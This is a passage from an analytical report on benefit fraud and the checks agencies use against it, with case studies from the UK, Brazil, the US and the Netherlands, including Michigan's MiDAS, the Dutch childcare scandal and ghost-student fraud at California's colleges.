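| 2024–25 | 9.7% at first, 9.5% in the 2026 edition | 3.3% |
| 2025–26 | 8.5% | 3.2% |

The figures for 2023–24 and the first figures for 2024–25 come from the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). According to the report, the DWP thinks 3.1% is the fairer starting point for the last column, because many overpayments that used to occur in tax credits now occur in Universal Credit. The overall rate is almost back to its pre-pandemic level on that measure, but still a third higher on the narrower one.

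Fraud accounted for 6.8% of Universal Credit spending in 2025–26, or £5.42 billion. Claimants' mistakes added 0.9% and officials' mistakes 0.8%. More than 60% of the fraud came from people who had not declared earnings, savings or a partner they lived with. Most of it is therefore eligibility fraud, which identity checks do not catch.

In Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 14th May 2026* (2026), the DWP minister Andrew Western says that Universal Credit overpayments have fallen below their pre-pandemic level, but the DWP's statistical release calls the two levels similar. According to the release, the latest fall, from 9.5% to 8.5%, was not statistically significant. The longer fall from 14.7% is much too large to be chance. If the rate had stayed at 14.7%, the DWP would have overpaid about £11.6 billion in 2025–26 instead of £6.7 billion.

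One of the main controls is now the targeted case review, in which staff check existing awards one at a time and ask claimants for evidence such as bank statements. This works well against eligibility fraud because a bank statement can show wages or savings that the claimant left out, but it is slow and expensive. The NAO reports that the DWP has received £6.7 billion earmarked for work on fraud and error. The department estimates that its counter-fraud work saved £4.5 billion between April 2022 and March 2025.

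The sample results are consistent with the reviews having helped. Overpayments remained common, falling only from 24% of Universal Credit claims in 2021–22 to 21% in 2025–26, but the proportion of reviews that found someone did not qualify at all fell from 12.5% to 7.0%. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, as people who claimed during the pandemic found work and left the benefit. The published rates can't separate this from the effect of the reviews.

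The British government has promised to save £14.6 billion by 2030–31 through case reviews and new legal powers, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). It also wants to cut the overall overpayment rate to 2.8% by 2028–29, according to Westminster Brief.

AI has not visibly reversed the trend, but the latest sample covers claims reviewed between September 2024 and October 2025, before Muse and Dots existed. *AI's Impact on the Fraud Landscape* (Kimbell, 2025) reports on a July 2025 webinar, where Kelly Murphy of the DWP said the department had set up an Enhanced Review Team for fraud involving AI, and that fairly unsophisticated methods still worked. Joshua Reddaway of the NAO said public bodies were not yet reporting that AI-driven attacks had overwhelmed them. Reddaway was more worried about criminals who break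 into one department's data and use it to create identities for claims against another. Criminals did much the same without AI in 2005, using the DWP's staff records.

### Brazil's sickness benefit without an examination

Brazil's National Social Security Institute (INSS) pays a benefit to insured workers who are temporarily too ill to work. Claimants used to need an examination by a government doctor. During the pandemic, when examinations were hard to get, the INSS began to accept medical certificates submitted online, according to Itabira Online. It later expanded this route, called Atestmed, and allowed awards of up to 180 days based on documents alone.

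The INSS received more than 1.6 million Atestmed requests in 2023, according to A Gazeta do Acre's *INSS utiliza inteligência artificial para combater fraudes em atestados médicos* (2024). It turned down 46% because information was missing or looked doubtful, and sent those workers for an examination. The 46% is not a fraud rate, because a doctor can easily leave a date off a genuine certificate.

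Handling cases online helped shorten the queue for examinations. Jornal do Tocantins' *INSS vai permitir pedido de auxílio-doença em agência dos Correios* reports that the number of pending appointments fell from 1.2 million in September 2023 to about 880,000.

Doctors' organisations think the new route encouraged fraud. In an opinion reproduced in Findes' *Informe Estratégico* (2024), Brazil's federal medical council argued that Atestmed had increased requests and led to an explosion of online platforms issuing false certificates. The association of government medical examiners wants to abolish Atestmed. Its legal argument is that Congress meant the exemption from examinations only for exceptional circumstances (ANMP, 2025). The examiners have an interest in ending Atestmed because it replaces some of their work, but Jornal de Brasília's *Atestados médicos falsos são vendidos por R$ 40 no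 WhatsApp* (2026) did find false certificates on sale through messaging apps for R$40, or a few pounds.

In January 2024 the INSS introduced an AI tool that checks the doctor's name, signature and registration number on a medical certificate, and the address the file came from. The agency also keeps a database of millions of certificates, so it can compare a new one with others from the same doctor. The agency has found different signatures under one doctor's name and refused a benefit as a result.

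These checks should work well against invented doctors and clumsy copies, but less well if a real doctor sells a certificate without seeing the patient, because the name, signature and registration number are all genuine. A tool that detects AI-made documents would not help either, since nothing in the file is necessarily forged. An internal audit, gov.br's *Relatório de avaliação dos procedimentos adotados pelo INSS*, recommended that the agency consider clearer procedures for its medical examiners to follow when a certificate shows signs of fraud.

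AI-made certificates add to a problem that already existed. Schmitz and colleagues classify the Brazilian benefit as a case where AI has made requests more complex, but they do not count it as a case where requests have increased. A false certificate already cost only R$40, very little compared with weeks of benefit. Making one for free would hardly change the financial incentive, though someone who would never buy one from a stranger might be willing to make one at home.

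The government also limited how much a certificate could bring in. It changed the limit three times in less than a year.

| Date | Longest award on documents alone |
|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | 180 days |
| June 2025 | 30 days, soon softened by a transition |
| October 2025 | 60 days, with no extension |
| March 2026 | 90 days |

A 30-day limit cuts the maximum payout from a false certificate by five sixths, even if nobody detects it. It also sends an honest worker with a four-month illness to the examination queue. O Popular's *Fila da perícia do INSS pode crescer acima do previsto* reports that the social security ministry and the INSS warned that this queue would reach 3.6 million by the end of 2025. The government then eased the limit, settling on 60 days in October (FIEC, 2025).

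Jornal de Brasília's *Fila da perícia do INSS cai 59% e atinge menor patamar* (2026) reports that the queue has since fallen by 59% to its lowest level in almost three years. The wait for the benefit fell from 71 days in August 2023 to 30 days in June 2026. Atestmed probably helped, since people who get a short award based on documents don't need an appointment, but these figures don't isolate its effect.

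New rules from November 2026 let anyone refused on documents alone ask for a second review within ten days and send new evidence, according to Rodrigues (2026), in *Governo altera regras da perícia para concessão do auxílio-doença*. After two refusals in a row, the next request must go to an examination, in person or by video. This helps sick people with poor paperwork, but it does nothing about a convincing false certificate, because the INSS pays that claim the first time and no doctor examines the claimant.

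The limits and examination rules have moved back and forth, but that alone is not an arms race, and the reports from Brazil cover the government's moves in much more detail than the forgers'. The government has nevertheless kept the route open. In September 2026 it extended the rule allowing benefits to be awarded based on documents by another 365 days, according to *INSS amplia prazo de auxílio-doença sem perícia; veja o que muda* (Coimbra, 2026).

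### The Employee Retention Credit

The Employee Retention Credit, which Congress created in March 2020, refunded payroll tax to American employers who kept paying staff during the pandemic. To qualify, most employers had to show that a government order had fully or partly shut their business, or that their revenue had fallen sharply.

Congress made the credit much more attractive in December 2020 by opening it to firms that had been excluded for taking a government-backed pandemic loan. It also made the credit more generous for 2021. An employer could get up to $5,000 per worker for 2020 and $21,000 for 2021, so a firm with 20 workers could receive as much as $520,000 in total.

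Employers could also claim long afterwards by amending an old payroll tax return. They had until April 2024 to claim for most of 2020 and until April 2025 to claim for 2021. They reported wages and tax amounts on the form but did not have to attach the government order or explain how it had affected the business, so in that respect the credit worked like a self-certified benefit.

A large industry of promoters grew up around it. They advertised on radio and online, told firms that almost everybody qualified, and often took up to a quarter of the refund, or $130,000 on a $520,000 refund. Some read the rules very broadly, for example by counting a supplier's difficulties as a shutdown of the customer's business. The business owner signed the claim and remained liable for the tax, even if the promoter had filled in the whole form.

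The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) noticed partly because claims kept arriving long after the pandemic had ended. By September 2023 it had received about 3.6 million claims. More than 600,000 were still waiting to be processed, almost all of them received in the previous 90 days. Such a large surge so late suggested that marketing was driving it, although an honest firm could still discover the credit two years late.

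On 14 September 2023 the IRS stopped processing new claims. It kept working on those it already had, but raised its target processing time from 90 days to 180. The halt protected public money while the agency worked out what to do, but it also delayed payments to firms that qualified, some of which had already waited a long time.

The IRS then digitised more than a million paper claims, worth about $86 billion, and analysed them for warning signs such as claims for too many quarters, wages that did not match other returns, or a business that did not exist in the period. It published the results in June 2024.

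| Group | Share of claims | What the IRS planned |
|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of error | 10% to 20% | Refuse most of them |
| An unacceptable level of risk | 60% to 70% | Analyse them further |
| Low risk | 10% to 20% | Start paying those with no warning signs |

The most interesting result is the size of the middle group, the questionable claims that the IRS had reason to doubt but could not yet call wrong. Risk scoring quickly sorted out the extremes, but most of the work remained. For example, the tax return did not contain the facts needed to determine whether a state governor's order had partly suspended a particular restaurant's business.

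That summer the IRS sent about 28,000 refusals, which it said would prevent up to $5 billion in payments, or almost $180,000 a claim. Sums this large justify far more checking per claim than most welfare agencies could afford. If an official spent two days on each case, at a cost of $1,000, the check would cost less than 1% of the money at stake. For a PIP claim, the same check would cost about a fifth of a year's standard daily living payment.

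The IRS also gave employers a way to back out. From October 2023, a firm that had not yet received or cashed its refund could withdraw the claim without penalty, as if it had never filed. From December 2023 to March 2024, a firm that had already received the money could settle by paying back 80% and naming its promoter. The IRS let these firms keep the rest because many had paid promoters a cut that they could not recover.

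About 2,600 firms used that first settlement scheme, disclosing $1.09 billion in credits. By August 2024, firms had also withdrawn claims worth about $677 million. These sums are useful and did not require thousands of audits, but together they equal only about 2% of the $86 billion in claims the IRS had analysed. Most firms with doubtful claims evidently preferred to wait. Some will have believed they qualified, and others may have thought an audit unlikely.

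In January 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred claims filed after that month, but it failed in the Senate. Congress did not pass a narrower version until July 2025, as part of a large tax law. That version blocked unpaid claims for the second half of 2021 that employers had filed after 31 January 2024, gave the IRS six years to challenge claims for that period, and added penalties for promoters who failed to check that clients qualified.

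A cut-off date is very effective at stopping weak claims, but because it applies without anyone assessing the claims, it also stops good ones. A firm that clearly qualified and met the deadline in force at the time could lose its refund because it filed in February 2024 instead of January.

### Stolen identities and weak claims

The four cases involve different kinds of false or doubtful claim, and each kind called for a different check.

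| Surge | Main problem | Checks that suited it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax credits website | Stolen identities | Closing the route; identity checks before payment |
| Universal Credit advances | Stolen or borrowed identities | An interview before payment |
| Universal Credit after 2020 | Real people hiding earnings, savings or partners | Bank statements and reviews of existing awards |
| Brazil's sickness benefit | Real people with false or inadequate certificates | Comparing certificates; shorter awards; examinations |
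| Employee Retention Credit | Real firms with weak claims, often through promoters | A pause; risk scoring; withdrawal; penalties for promoters |

Identity fraud was easier to stop once the agency acted. Thieves needed to file many claims, so the claims arrived in a rush and shared features that staff could look for. A single requirement, such as attending an interview, made every stolen identity less useful. The main failure was that HMRC watched the fraud grow for about a year before it closed the website.

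Weak claims from real applicants took longer to deal with and left more cases in doubt. Confirming in an interview that a restaurant owner exists would not have shown whether the restaurant qualified for the credit. The agency needed evidence from a third party, such as a bank or an examining doctor, which takes staff time. Offering to let applicants withdraw their claims is also more useful here, because an honest applicant who had bad advice may accept, while an impostor has no reason to reply.

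The role of promoters is the hardest part of the American case to apply to AI. A promoter that files thousands of claims has an address and a bank account, so Congress could threaten it with penalties. A claimant who gets the same bad advice from a general chatbot pays no share of the award, and the agency may never learn that thousands of claims relied on that advice.

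## Whom tighter checks stop

In 2005, the pattern HMRC used to spot false tax credit claims also matched thousands of genuine ones, and more than half of the claims California suspended in early 2021 were legitimate. Careless checks are part of the reason, but the share of honest people among those an agency flags also depends on how common fraud is.

Suppose an agency receives a million claims, of which 2% are fraudulent. Its check catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 3% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 18,000 fraudulent claims and 29,400 honest ones, so 62% of the claims it flags are honest. A software company would probably advertise the check as almost 97% accurate, because that is the share of all claims it classifies correctly.

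| Fraudulent share of claims | Frauds flagged | Honest claimants flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 29,940 | 94% |
| 2% | 18,000 | 29,400 | 62% |
| 20% | 180,000 | 24,000 | 12% |

If $q$ is the fraudulent share of claims, the honest share of those flagged is

$$\frac{0.03(1-q)}{0.03(1-q)+0.9q}.$$

This equals one half when $q$ is about 3.2%. Below that, most flagged people are honest.

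A check that suits a surge can therefore do harm after the surge passes, even if nobody changes it. When fraud falls from 20% to 2%, the check catches 90% fewer frauds but flags a slightly larger number of honest people. Managers who look only at total flags would see a fall from 204,000 to 47,400 and might conclude that nothing is wrong.

The harm depends on what happens after people are flagged. Suppose staff contact all 47,400 of them, clear nine in ten of the honest claimants and wrongly clear one in ten of the fraudsters. That leaves 16,200 fraudsters and 2,940 honest claimants still flagged, so the honest share of flagged people drops from 62% to 15%. At half an hour each, the conversations would occupy about 15 full-time staff for a year.

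### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software flag a claim and then issue a finding of fraud without anyone speaking to the claimant.

Michigan's unemployment agency had been under pressure since the Great Recession. State auditors estimated that overpayments and fraud it had failed to catch cost $260 million, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). The agency also owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). A consulting firm, CSG, advised the agency to change a culture in which staff avoided fraud findings because they thought them too harsh.

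The new software was called MiDAS, short for Michigan Integrated Data Automated System. US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a ruling in a case that claimants brought, sets out how it worked. The judge called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", since it followed fixed rules:

1. The software looked for differences between the wages an employer had reported and what the claimant had declared. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
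2. The claimant had 10 days to reply online, or 14 on paper. If no reply came, the software recorded that the claimant had lied on purpose. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also wrote that any mistake was unintentional.
3. The agency demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.
4. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages.

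The questionnaire didn't warn people that not replying would count as fraud. CSG had recommended a clearer form and wanted an examiner to review each decision, but the agency adopted neither.

Failure to reply was a particularly poor sign of fraud because many of the claims were old. Kohl writes in *Automated Stategraft* that the agency reviewed claims from as far back as 2007 and sent notices to addresses that people had left. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the court case is named, stopped receiving benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, when she had little reason to check it. A year later, it billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

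The agency also averaged wages over a whole quarter. A worker might earn $1,300 a week for five weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. The employer would report $6,500, which the agency would average to $500 a week over 13 weeks. The claimant would then appear to have earned $500 in each of the eight weeks for which they truthfully declared no earnings.

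### How often Michigan was wrong

The best-known figure, that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong, comes from an early review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Kohl applies it to the whole programme, as does *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025). The state's complete review covered every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which the claimant had not appealed, and it gives lower figures (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

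| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then a member of staff | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both | 62,784 | About 70% |

These rates correspond to the 62% in the opening example. They measure the share of accusations that the state withdrew, not the share of all honest claimants it accused.

The second row shows a limit of human review. Staff who took part in these decisions could apply the software's rules, which counted an unanswered questionnaire as deliberate fraud. An official who applies a bad rule by hand will repeat many of the software's mistakes. Review helps when the official can ask the claimant what happened and is free to believe the answer.

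The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to cheat. That account may be slightly too favorable to the agency. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives reasons for 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement, and 72% of the reversed determinations had relied on averaged wages. In those cases, the agency usually had no weekly figures to show that the person had been overpaid. The state's statement and these figures cover different groups of cases, so both could be true.

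The agency could have found the problem within weeks by properly investigating a random 100 of the first automatic findings. If staff had reversed 85 of them, they would have known that the true error rate was between about 77% and 91%. Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies have a legal duty to run such tests, because due process requires courts to weigh the risk of wrongly taking a benefit away, which they can't do if the agency hasn't measured it.

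Income from penalties and interest may have made the agency less inclined to ask questions. Its fund for that income grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature took $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

### What the accused got back

The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The state settled a federal lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, by agreeing to suspend collection and review the findings. By August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Michigan later banned fraud findings that rest only on discrepancies spotted by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%.

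A second settlement, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, compensated people for harm beyond the money taken, such as lost homes and ruined credit. The court gave final approval to the $20 million settlement in January 2024, according to Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people share it, averaging roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. Other people the agency had wrongly accused got nothing from it because eligibility depended partly on when the state first took their money (Michigan Public, 2022).

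Cahoo's own case went less well. A federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the remaining claims, according to FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*. The judges reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took anything. But a chance to appeal does little for someone who never sees the notice. Kohl writes that the agency still treats findings as final if nobody appealed in time, and still garnishes some people's wages to collect what it says they owe.

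Michigan replaced its unemployment computer system on 9 November 2026, according to *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (Briscoe, 2026). State officials say the new system will automate routine tasks so that staff can spend more time on complicated claims.

### Childcare benefit in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, based on parents' expected income and childcare use, and settles the account afterwards. This gets money to parents when the childcare bill arrives, but a parent who turns out not to qualify has usually spent it already.

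In 2013 it emerged that people had come from Bulgaria, registered in the Netherlands, claimed benefits and gone home as soon as the money arrived, without telling the Dutch authorities. The outcry was one reason the tax office took a more aggressive approach to suspected benefit fraud by people without Dutch nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2023).

The harshest part of that approach was a repayment rule. Parents had to pay a share of their childcare costs, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid all of it, the tax office could reclaim the whole year's benefit. For example, a parent with €10,000 in childcare costs and a benefit covering 80% would owe €2,000, but might be able to prove paying only €1,500. A proportional rule would cover 80% of the €9,500 in proven costs, or €7,600, so the parent would repay €400. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the tax office could reclaim the full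 €8,000.

This rule turned small mistakes into ruinous debts, regardless of the parent's intent. One mother told a parliamentary inquiry that the tax office had ordered her to repay €200,000. An earlier inquiry concluded that an honest administrative error alone could set off a fraud investigation, Associated Press reported in December 2020.

The tax office also used software to score applications by their risk of being wrong, and staff examined those with high scores. For part of that time, the software treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Checking high-scoring groups more often can make the scores look accurate even when they aren't. If two groups of 10,000 parents each make mistakes in 5% of claims, and officials check 40% of the first group and 10% of the second, they will find 200 mistakes in the first and 50 in the second. Anybody who compares only those totals will wrongly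 conclude that the first group is four times as careless.

Officials also singled out about 11,000 families with dual nationality, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). Prime Minister Mark Rutte denied that much of the scandal resulted directly from racism within the tax service. His government resigned in January 2021 over the inquiry's findings.

Appeals didn't protect these parents either, though for a different reason than in Michigan. Parents who received every letter and appealed on time could still lose, because the judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, kept approving this approach even after its consequences were known, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The court apologised in 2021.

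### Paying the Dutch victims

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim. By the end of 2025 officials had assessed all of the roughly 69,000 applications, according to a government letter to parliament. Eerste Kamer (2026), a document from the upper house of parliament, records that about 60% of recognised victims received the minimum. The average payment was about €40,400 and the total was over €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recipients. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had also applied for compensation for further losses.

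A flat payment is a sensible way to help people quickly when the records are poor and the victims have already waited years. But like the original benefit, it can go to people who don't qualify. The newspaper NRC reported that the finance ministry paid at least 20,000 parents who weren't victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). At €30,000 each, that would be at least €600 million.

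NRC relied on seven people close to the scheme and on internal emails and memos, so the number is not an official finding. If it is roughly right, nearly half of the recipients should not have qualified. The Netherlands would then have paid too easily, reclaimed too harshly, and then paid too easily again.

### The three-day hold on American telephone claims

The Social Security Administration made a smaller mistake in 2025 and corrected it much faster. In March, an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting drive led by Elon Musk, said on television that 40% of calls to change bank details came from fraudsters. In fact, the agency had found that 40% of fraud involving bank details was associated with phone calls, according to Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025).

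The share of fraud that happens by phone can be very different from the share of phone calls that are fraudulent. Suppose thieves make 2,500 fraudulent changes to bank details a year, 1,000 of them by phone, and the agency handles a million calls about bank details in that year. Then 40% of the fraud happens by phone, but only 0.1% of the calls are fraudulent.

The agency first announced that people could no longer claim benefits by phone. About a week later it limited the ban to retirement, survivor and family benefits. It then replaced the ban with an anti-fraud check. From 14 April 2025 people could make every type of claim by phone again, according to an announcement by the Social Security Administration (2025). Staff had to hold each claim for up to three business days while software looked for signs of fraud, and anyone it flagged had to prove their identity at an office. After objections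 from inside the agency, managers exempted disability claims.

By mid-May the agency had checked more than 110,000 claims, flagged fewer than 1% of them, and found two that were probably fraudulent. So at most about 1,100 claimants came under suspicion, a much lower rate than in the opening example. The main harm came from the hold, which applied to everyone, including claimants the software hadn't flagged.

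Stephen Evangelista, the deputy commissioner for operations, asked for an end to the hold in a memo of 9 May, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (2025). He wrote that the hold had cut field offices' ability to process retirement claims on time by 25% and had produced "no appreciable results in terms of actual fraud". News reports described this as a 25% slowdown in processing, which is not quite equivalent, because an office can miss many more deadlines even if the typical claim takes only a few days longer.

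The agency also had more than 140,000 unprocessed retirement claims over 60 days old. The hold probably made that backlog harder to clear, but it can't have created it, because people had filed those claims before the hold began.

The agency dropped the hold in mid-May, about a month after introducing it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). It kept the software but planned to flag only the most suspicious claims, and to send any flagged after a decision to a specialist team. Changing course was easier than it had been in Michigan or the Netherlands because the agency had tracked the check's results from the start, and had delayed payments instead of accusing people of fraud and demanding money back.

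### Fraud that nobody attempts

Supporters of strict checks can fairly object that flags don't include the people a check deters from filing. Suppose that 5% of the million claims in the opening example would be fraudulent without the check, and that news of the check cuts this to 2%. The check then prevents about 30,000 frauds that never appear in the agency's records, on top of the 18,000 it catches. The more fraud a check deters, the larger the share of honest people among those it flags. Many false positives can therefore result from either a useless check or a very successful one.

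Only 0.3% of the Social Security Administration's payments for old age, survivors and disability are improper, including honest mistakes and missing paperwork, which suggests that there were never many would-be thieves. Deterrence could also explain why the agency found only two suspicious claims, but only if thieves gave up within days of the announcement. Comparing telephone claims with online ones before, during and after the hold would be a better test of deterrence.

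The agency's best evidence of deterrence comes from requests to change bank details. Between 29 March and 26 April 2025, its new tools flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers after someone requested a change by phone and failed a security measure. Up to 72% of the people flagged didn't try again. A spokesperson called this "a strong indicator that many attempts may not have been legitimate" and estimated the savings at $19.9 million.

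A thief who fails a security check will probably give up, but so will some pensioners who can't get a code from a website or travel to an office. If 72% of 20,000 people dropped out, that is 14,400 people, and we can't tell from the figures how many were thieves. The agency could have found out fairly cheaply by calling a random 300 of the accounts' real owners, whose contact details it already had, and asking whether they had requested the change.

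In Washington State in 2020, significant payments to impostors stopped after the state introduced new checks. This is also consistent with deterrence, but thieves may have kept trying and been blocked. To distinguish deterrence from detection, an agency needs to count attempts as well as payments, and to track whether thieves have moved to another state or benefit.

Michigan's penalties are a poor test because accusing people over claims from years earlier could not change what they had written on those claims. It could only frighten future claimants, including honest ones. Suppose an honest person is due $5,000 and faces a 3% risk of a false accusation that costs $25,000 (repayment plus a 400% penalty). The expected cost is $750, or 15% of the benefit. With a 100% penalty, it is $300. People who know their claim is false face a much higher risk of being caught, so a penalty can still deter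 them more. But that advantage shrinks as false accusations become more common, because honesty then offers less protection.

### What unchecked fraud costs claimants

Weak checks can also hurt the people who depend on benefits. Michigan paid out at least $3.9 billion in improper unemployment payments during the pandemic, according to a state audit, and will probably never recover most of it, Bridge Michigan reported. By January 2022, the figure for fraud alone had reached $8.5 billion, more than a fifth of the $39 billion the state had paid out. That far exceeds the two sums of roughly $20 million that Michigan returned or paid to people it had accused, although those sums leave out most of what the accusations cost them.

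Some frauds take money directly from a claimant. In September 2025 the SSA Office of the Inspector General reported in its *News Posts* that beneficiaries had not authorised some telephone changes to their bank details, and that payments had been misdirected as a result. This kind of fraud accounts for less than 0.0003% of total benefits, but a pensioner who lives on one monthly payment could miss the rent because of it.

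The effect on public support is harder to measure. Officials in both Michigan and the Netherlands introduced harsh rules after reports that criminals or careless staff had cost the public money. Two cases can't show that scandals usually lead to harsh rules, and neither includes a measure of voters' opinions. Still, they give claimants' advocates a reason to want modest checks early, before a scandal makes severe ones popular.

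Even a modest check can burden some people. Social Security claimants who want to change their bank details by phone now have to get a one-time code from their online account first. That takes a few minutes for someone who uses the website. Anyone else has to go to an office, and Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, an American think tank, worries that for many people the nearest one is far away and hard to reach.

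## Whether new checks hold against automated applicants

A check that sends honest people to a distant office is easier to justify if it also stops thieves who use AI. Some existing checks no longer do much to stop them, because AI can easily produce the evidence an official examines. Others still work because they depend on something a false applicant can't generate, such as an employer's confirmation that the job existed.

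### What AI can imitate

The checks in the table run from the one AI weakens most to the one it weakens least.

| What the agency tests | What AI changes | What can still expose a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| The wording of the claim | Anyone can write a fluent, detailed and individual account | Facts that conflict with other evidence; passages that appear in many claims |
| A document or image | A convincing copy costs almost nothing | The supposed issuer has no record of it |
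| The applicant's identity, checked remotely | A face or voice on a screen proves less | A phone number, device or bank account that many applicants share |
| Records held by others | Very little | A mismatch with wages, savings or other claims |
| An examination in person | Claimants can rehearse their answers | What the examiner sees; answers to unexpected questions |

The order reflects how well each check resists imitation, not how useful it is. Tax records will match perfectly if a thief applies in the victim's name, so an agency that relies on records also needs to verify the applicant's identity. An examiner can meet the right person and still misjudge how bad their back pain is.

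An agency can check a document more reliably by contacting its supposed issuer than by looking at it. For example, an official can ask a surgery whether it sent a doctor's letter. Lyon and Alencar's proposal that PIP claimants should provide verifiable evidence of the extra costs of their disability would require many such checks. AI can produce a plausible quotation for a stairlift in seconds, so the DWP would have to contact the supplier, and do the same for many smaller items.

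An imperfect check can still help against people who file in bulk, because they have to get past it for every claim. If a video interview takes a thief an hour and nine in ten attempts fail, each success takes about ten hours. But if software can sit the interview, failed attempts take up little of the thief's time, so the same failure rate does little to limit fraud.

### Fake students at California's colleges

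The best evidence of how checks perform against automated applicants comes from American student aid. Community colleges are public colleges that admit almost anyone, and low-income students can get a federal Pell grant of up to about $7,400. Some of the aid is for living costs, so it goes directly to students. Thieves enrol under stolen or invented identities, collect the money and disappear.

The pandemic made financial aid fraud at California's community colleges much easier. Classes moved online, so students no longer had to appear in person. The federal government also made it easier for students to prove they were eligible and offered one-time grants, according to KQED's *California community colleges losing millions to financial aid scams*. In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the central office for the state's 116 community colleges suspected that about 20% of applicants were fake.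 The suspected share rose to about 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025, according to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid*.

Most of these attempts failed. An Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025) counted 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. Criminals took at least $11.1 million that the colleges could not recover, or about $9 per fraudulent application. Fraud at that rate is profitable only if each application costs almost nothing to make, and automation helps most by lowering that cost.

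The colleges' governing board considered charging applicants up to $10. By this rough calculation, the fee would have cost thieves about as much as they gained, unless they paid it with stolen cards. Honest applicants would also have had to pay it, at colleges that exist partly to serve people with little money. The central office dropped the idea after fraud declined.

In early 2024, colleges instead introduced identity proofing by ID.me, which California had brought in to check unemployment claims in 2020. This halved confirmed fake applications within two weeks, according to *Fraud Prevention*, by the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office. But the check was still optional in May 2026, and only about half of students were completing it.

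Starting in summer 2025, many colleges also used AI to look for warning signs, such as a foreign internet address or a phone number shared with an applicant at another campus. Local News Matters' *Community colleges use AI to fight fraudsters* (2026) reports that thieves stole more than $13 million between January and May 2025, or about $2.6 million a month. Losses then fell to about $500,000 a month. They totaled $1.9 million in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about $6.5 million a year earlier.

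The 2026 figure could rise because colleges sometimes take months to discover a theft, and none of the figures include undetected theft. Still, late reports probably won't erase a fall of about 70%. Even at the peak, known losses were less than 1% of the aid that California's community college students received.

The fraud also harms students and people whose identities are stolen. Students told CalMatters that fake students were taking places in classes that real students needed to graduate. Identity theft victims can end up with debts. ABC News' *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (2026) describes a Wisconsin man who learned that somebody had enrolled him in college and applied for about $10,000 in loans in his name.

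### Federal identity checks

In June 2025 the federal government told colleges to verify the identities of some first-time applicants, a group of about 125,000 people that summer. The U.S. Department of Education says that within a week it found almost 150,000 suspect identities in current aid forms.

A more ambitious system followed on 26 April 2026. It scores each online application while the applicant is filling it in, as Federal Student Aid's *FAFSA Real-Time Fraud Detection* (2026) explains. (FAFSA is the federal aid form.)

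| Risk level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Low | The application proceeds normally |
| Moderate | The application proceeds, but the college sees a warning |
| High | The applicant must show an identity document and their face to a phone or tablet camera |
| Highest | The system rejects the application, and the applicant must go to the college to prove who they are |

This spares most students any extra work, which makes it much better than a universal hold. The camera check is harder on applicants because they have to finish it in one sitting. Someone whose passport is at their parents' house can't come back to it the next day and has to contact the college instead, as does anyone who fails the check.

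The department also screened forms it had received before the launch and selected about 300,000 for verification. If 5% of these came from real students, that would be 15,000 people. The department expects colleges to take no action on most applications that the new system rejects, because it thinks the vast majority are fraudulent. Critics quoted in *Education Department Launches New FAFSA Fraud Prevention Tool* (2026) point out that a college can't distinguish a thief from an eligible student who couldn't complete the check, so the student has to know to ask for help.

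The department's savings claims are much less convincing than the fall in California's losses. The department says it prevented more than $1 billion in fraud in 2025, including, by a later estimate, $171 million in California. An official at the colleges' central office told CalMatters that the 2025 federal policy had no impact there, because most colleges were already checking identities by video. The head of N2N, which sells fraud-detection software to the colleges and so also has an interest in the comparison, said there was "no basis" for the California figure and estimated that his own company had prevented $34 million.

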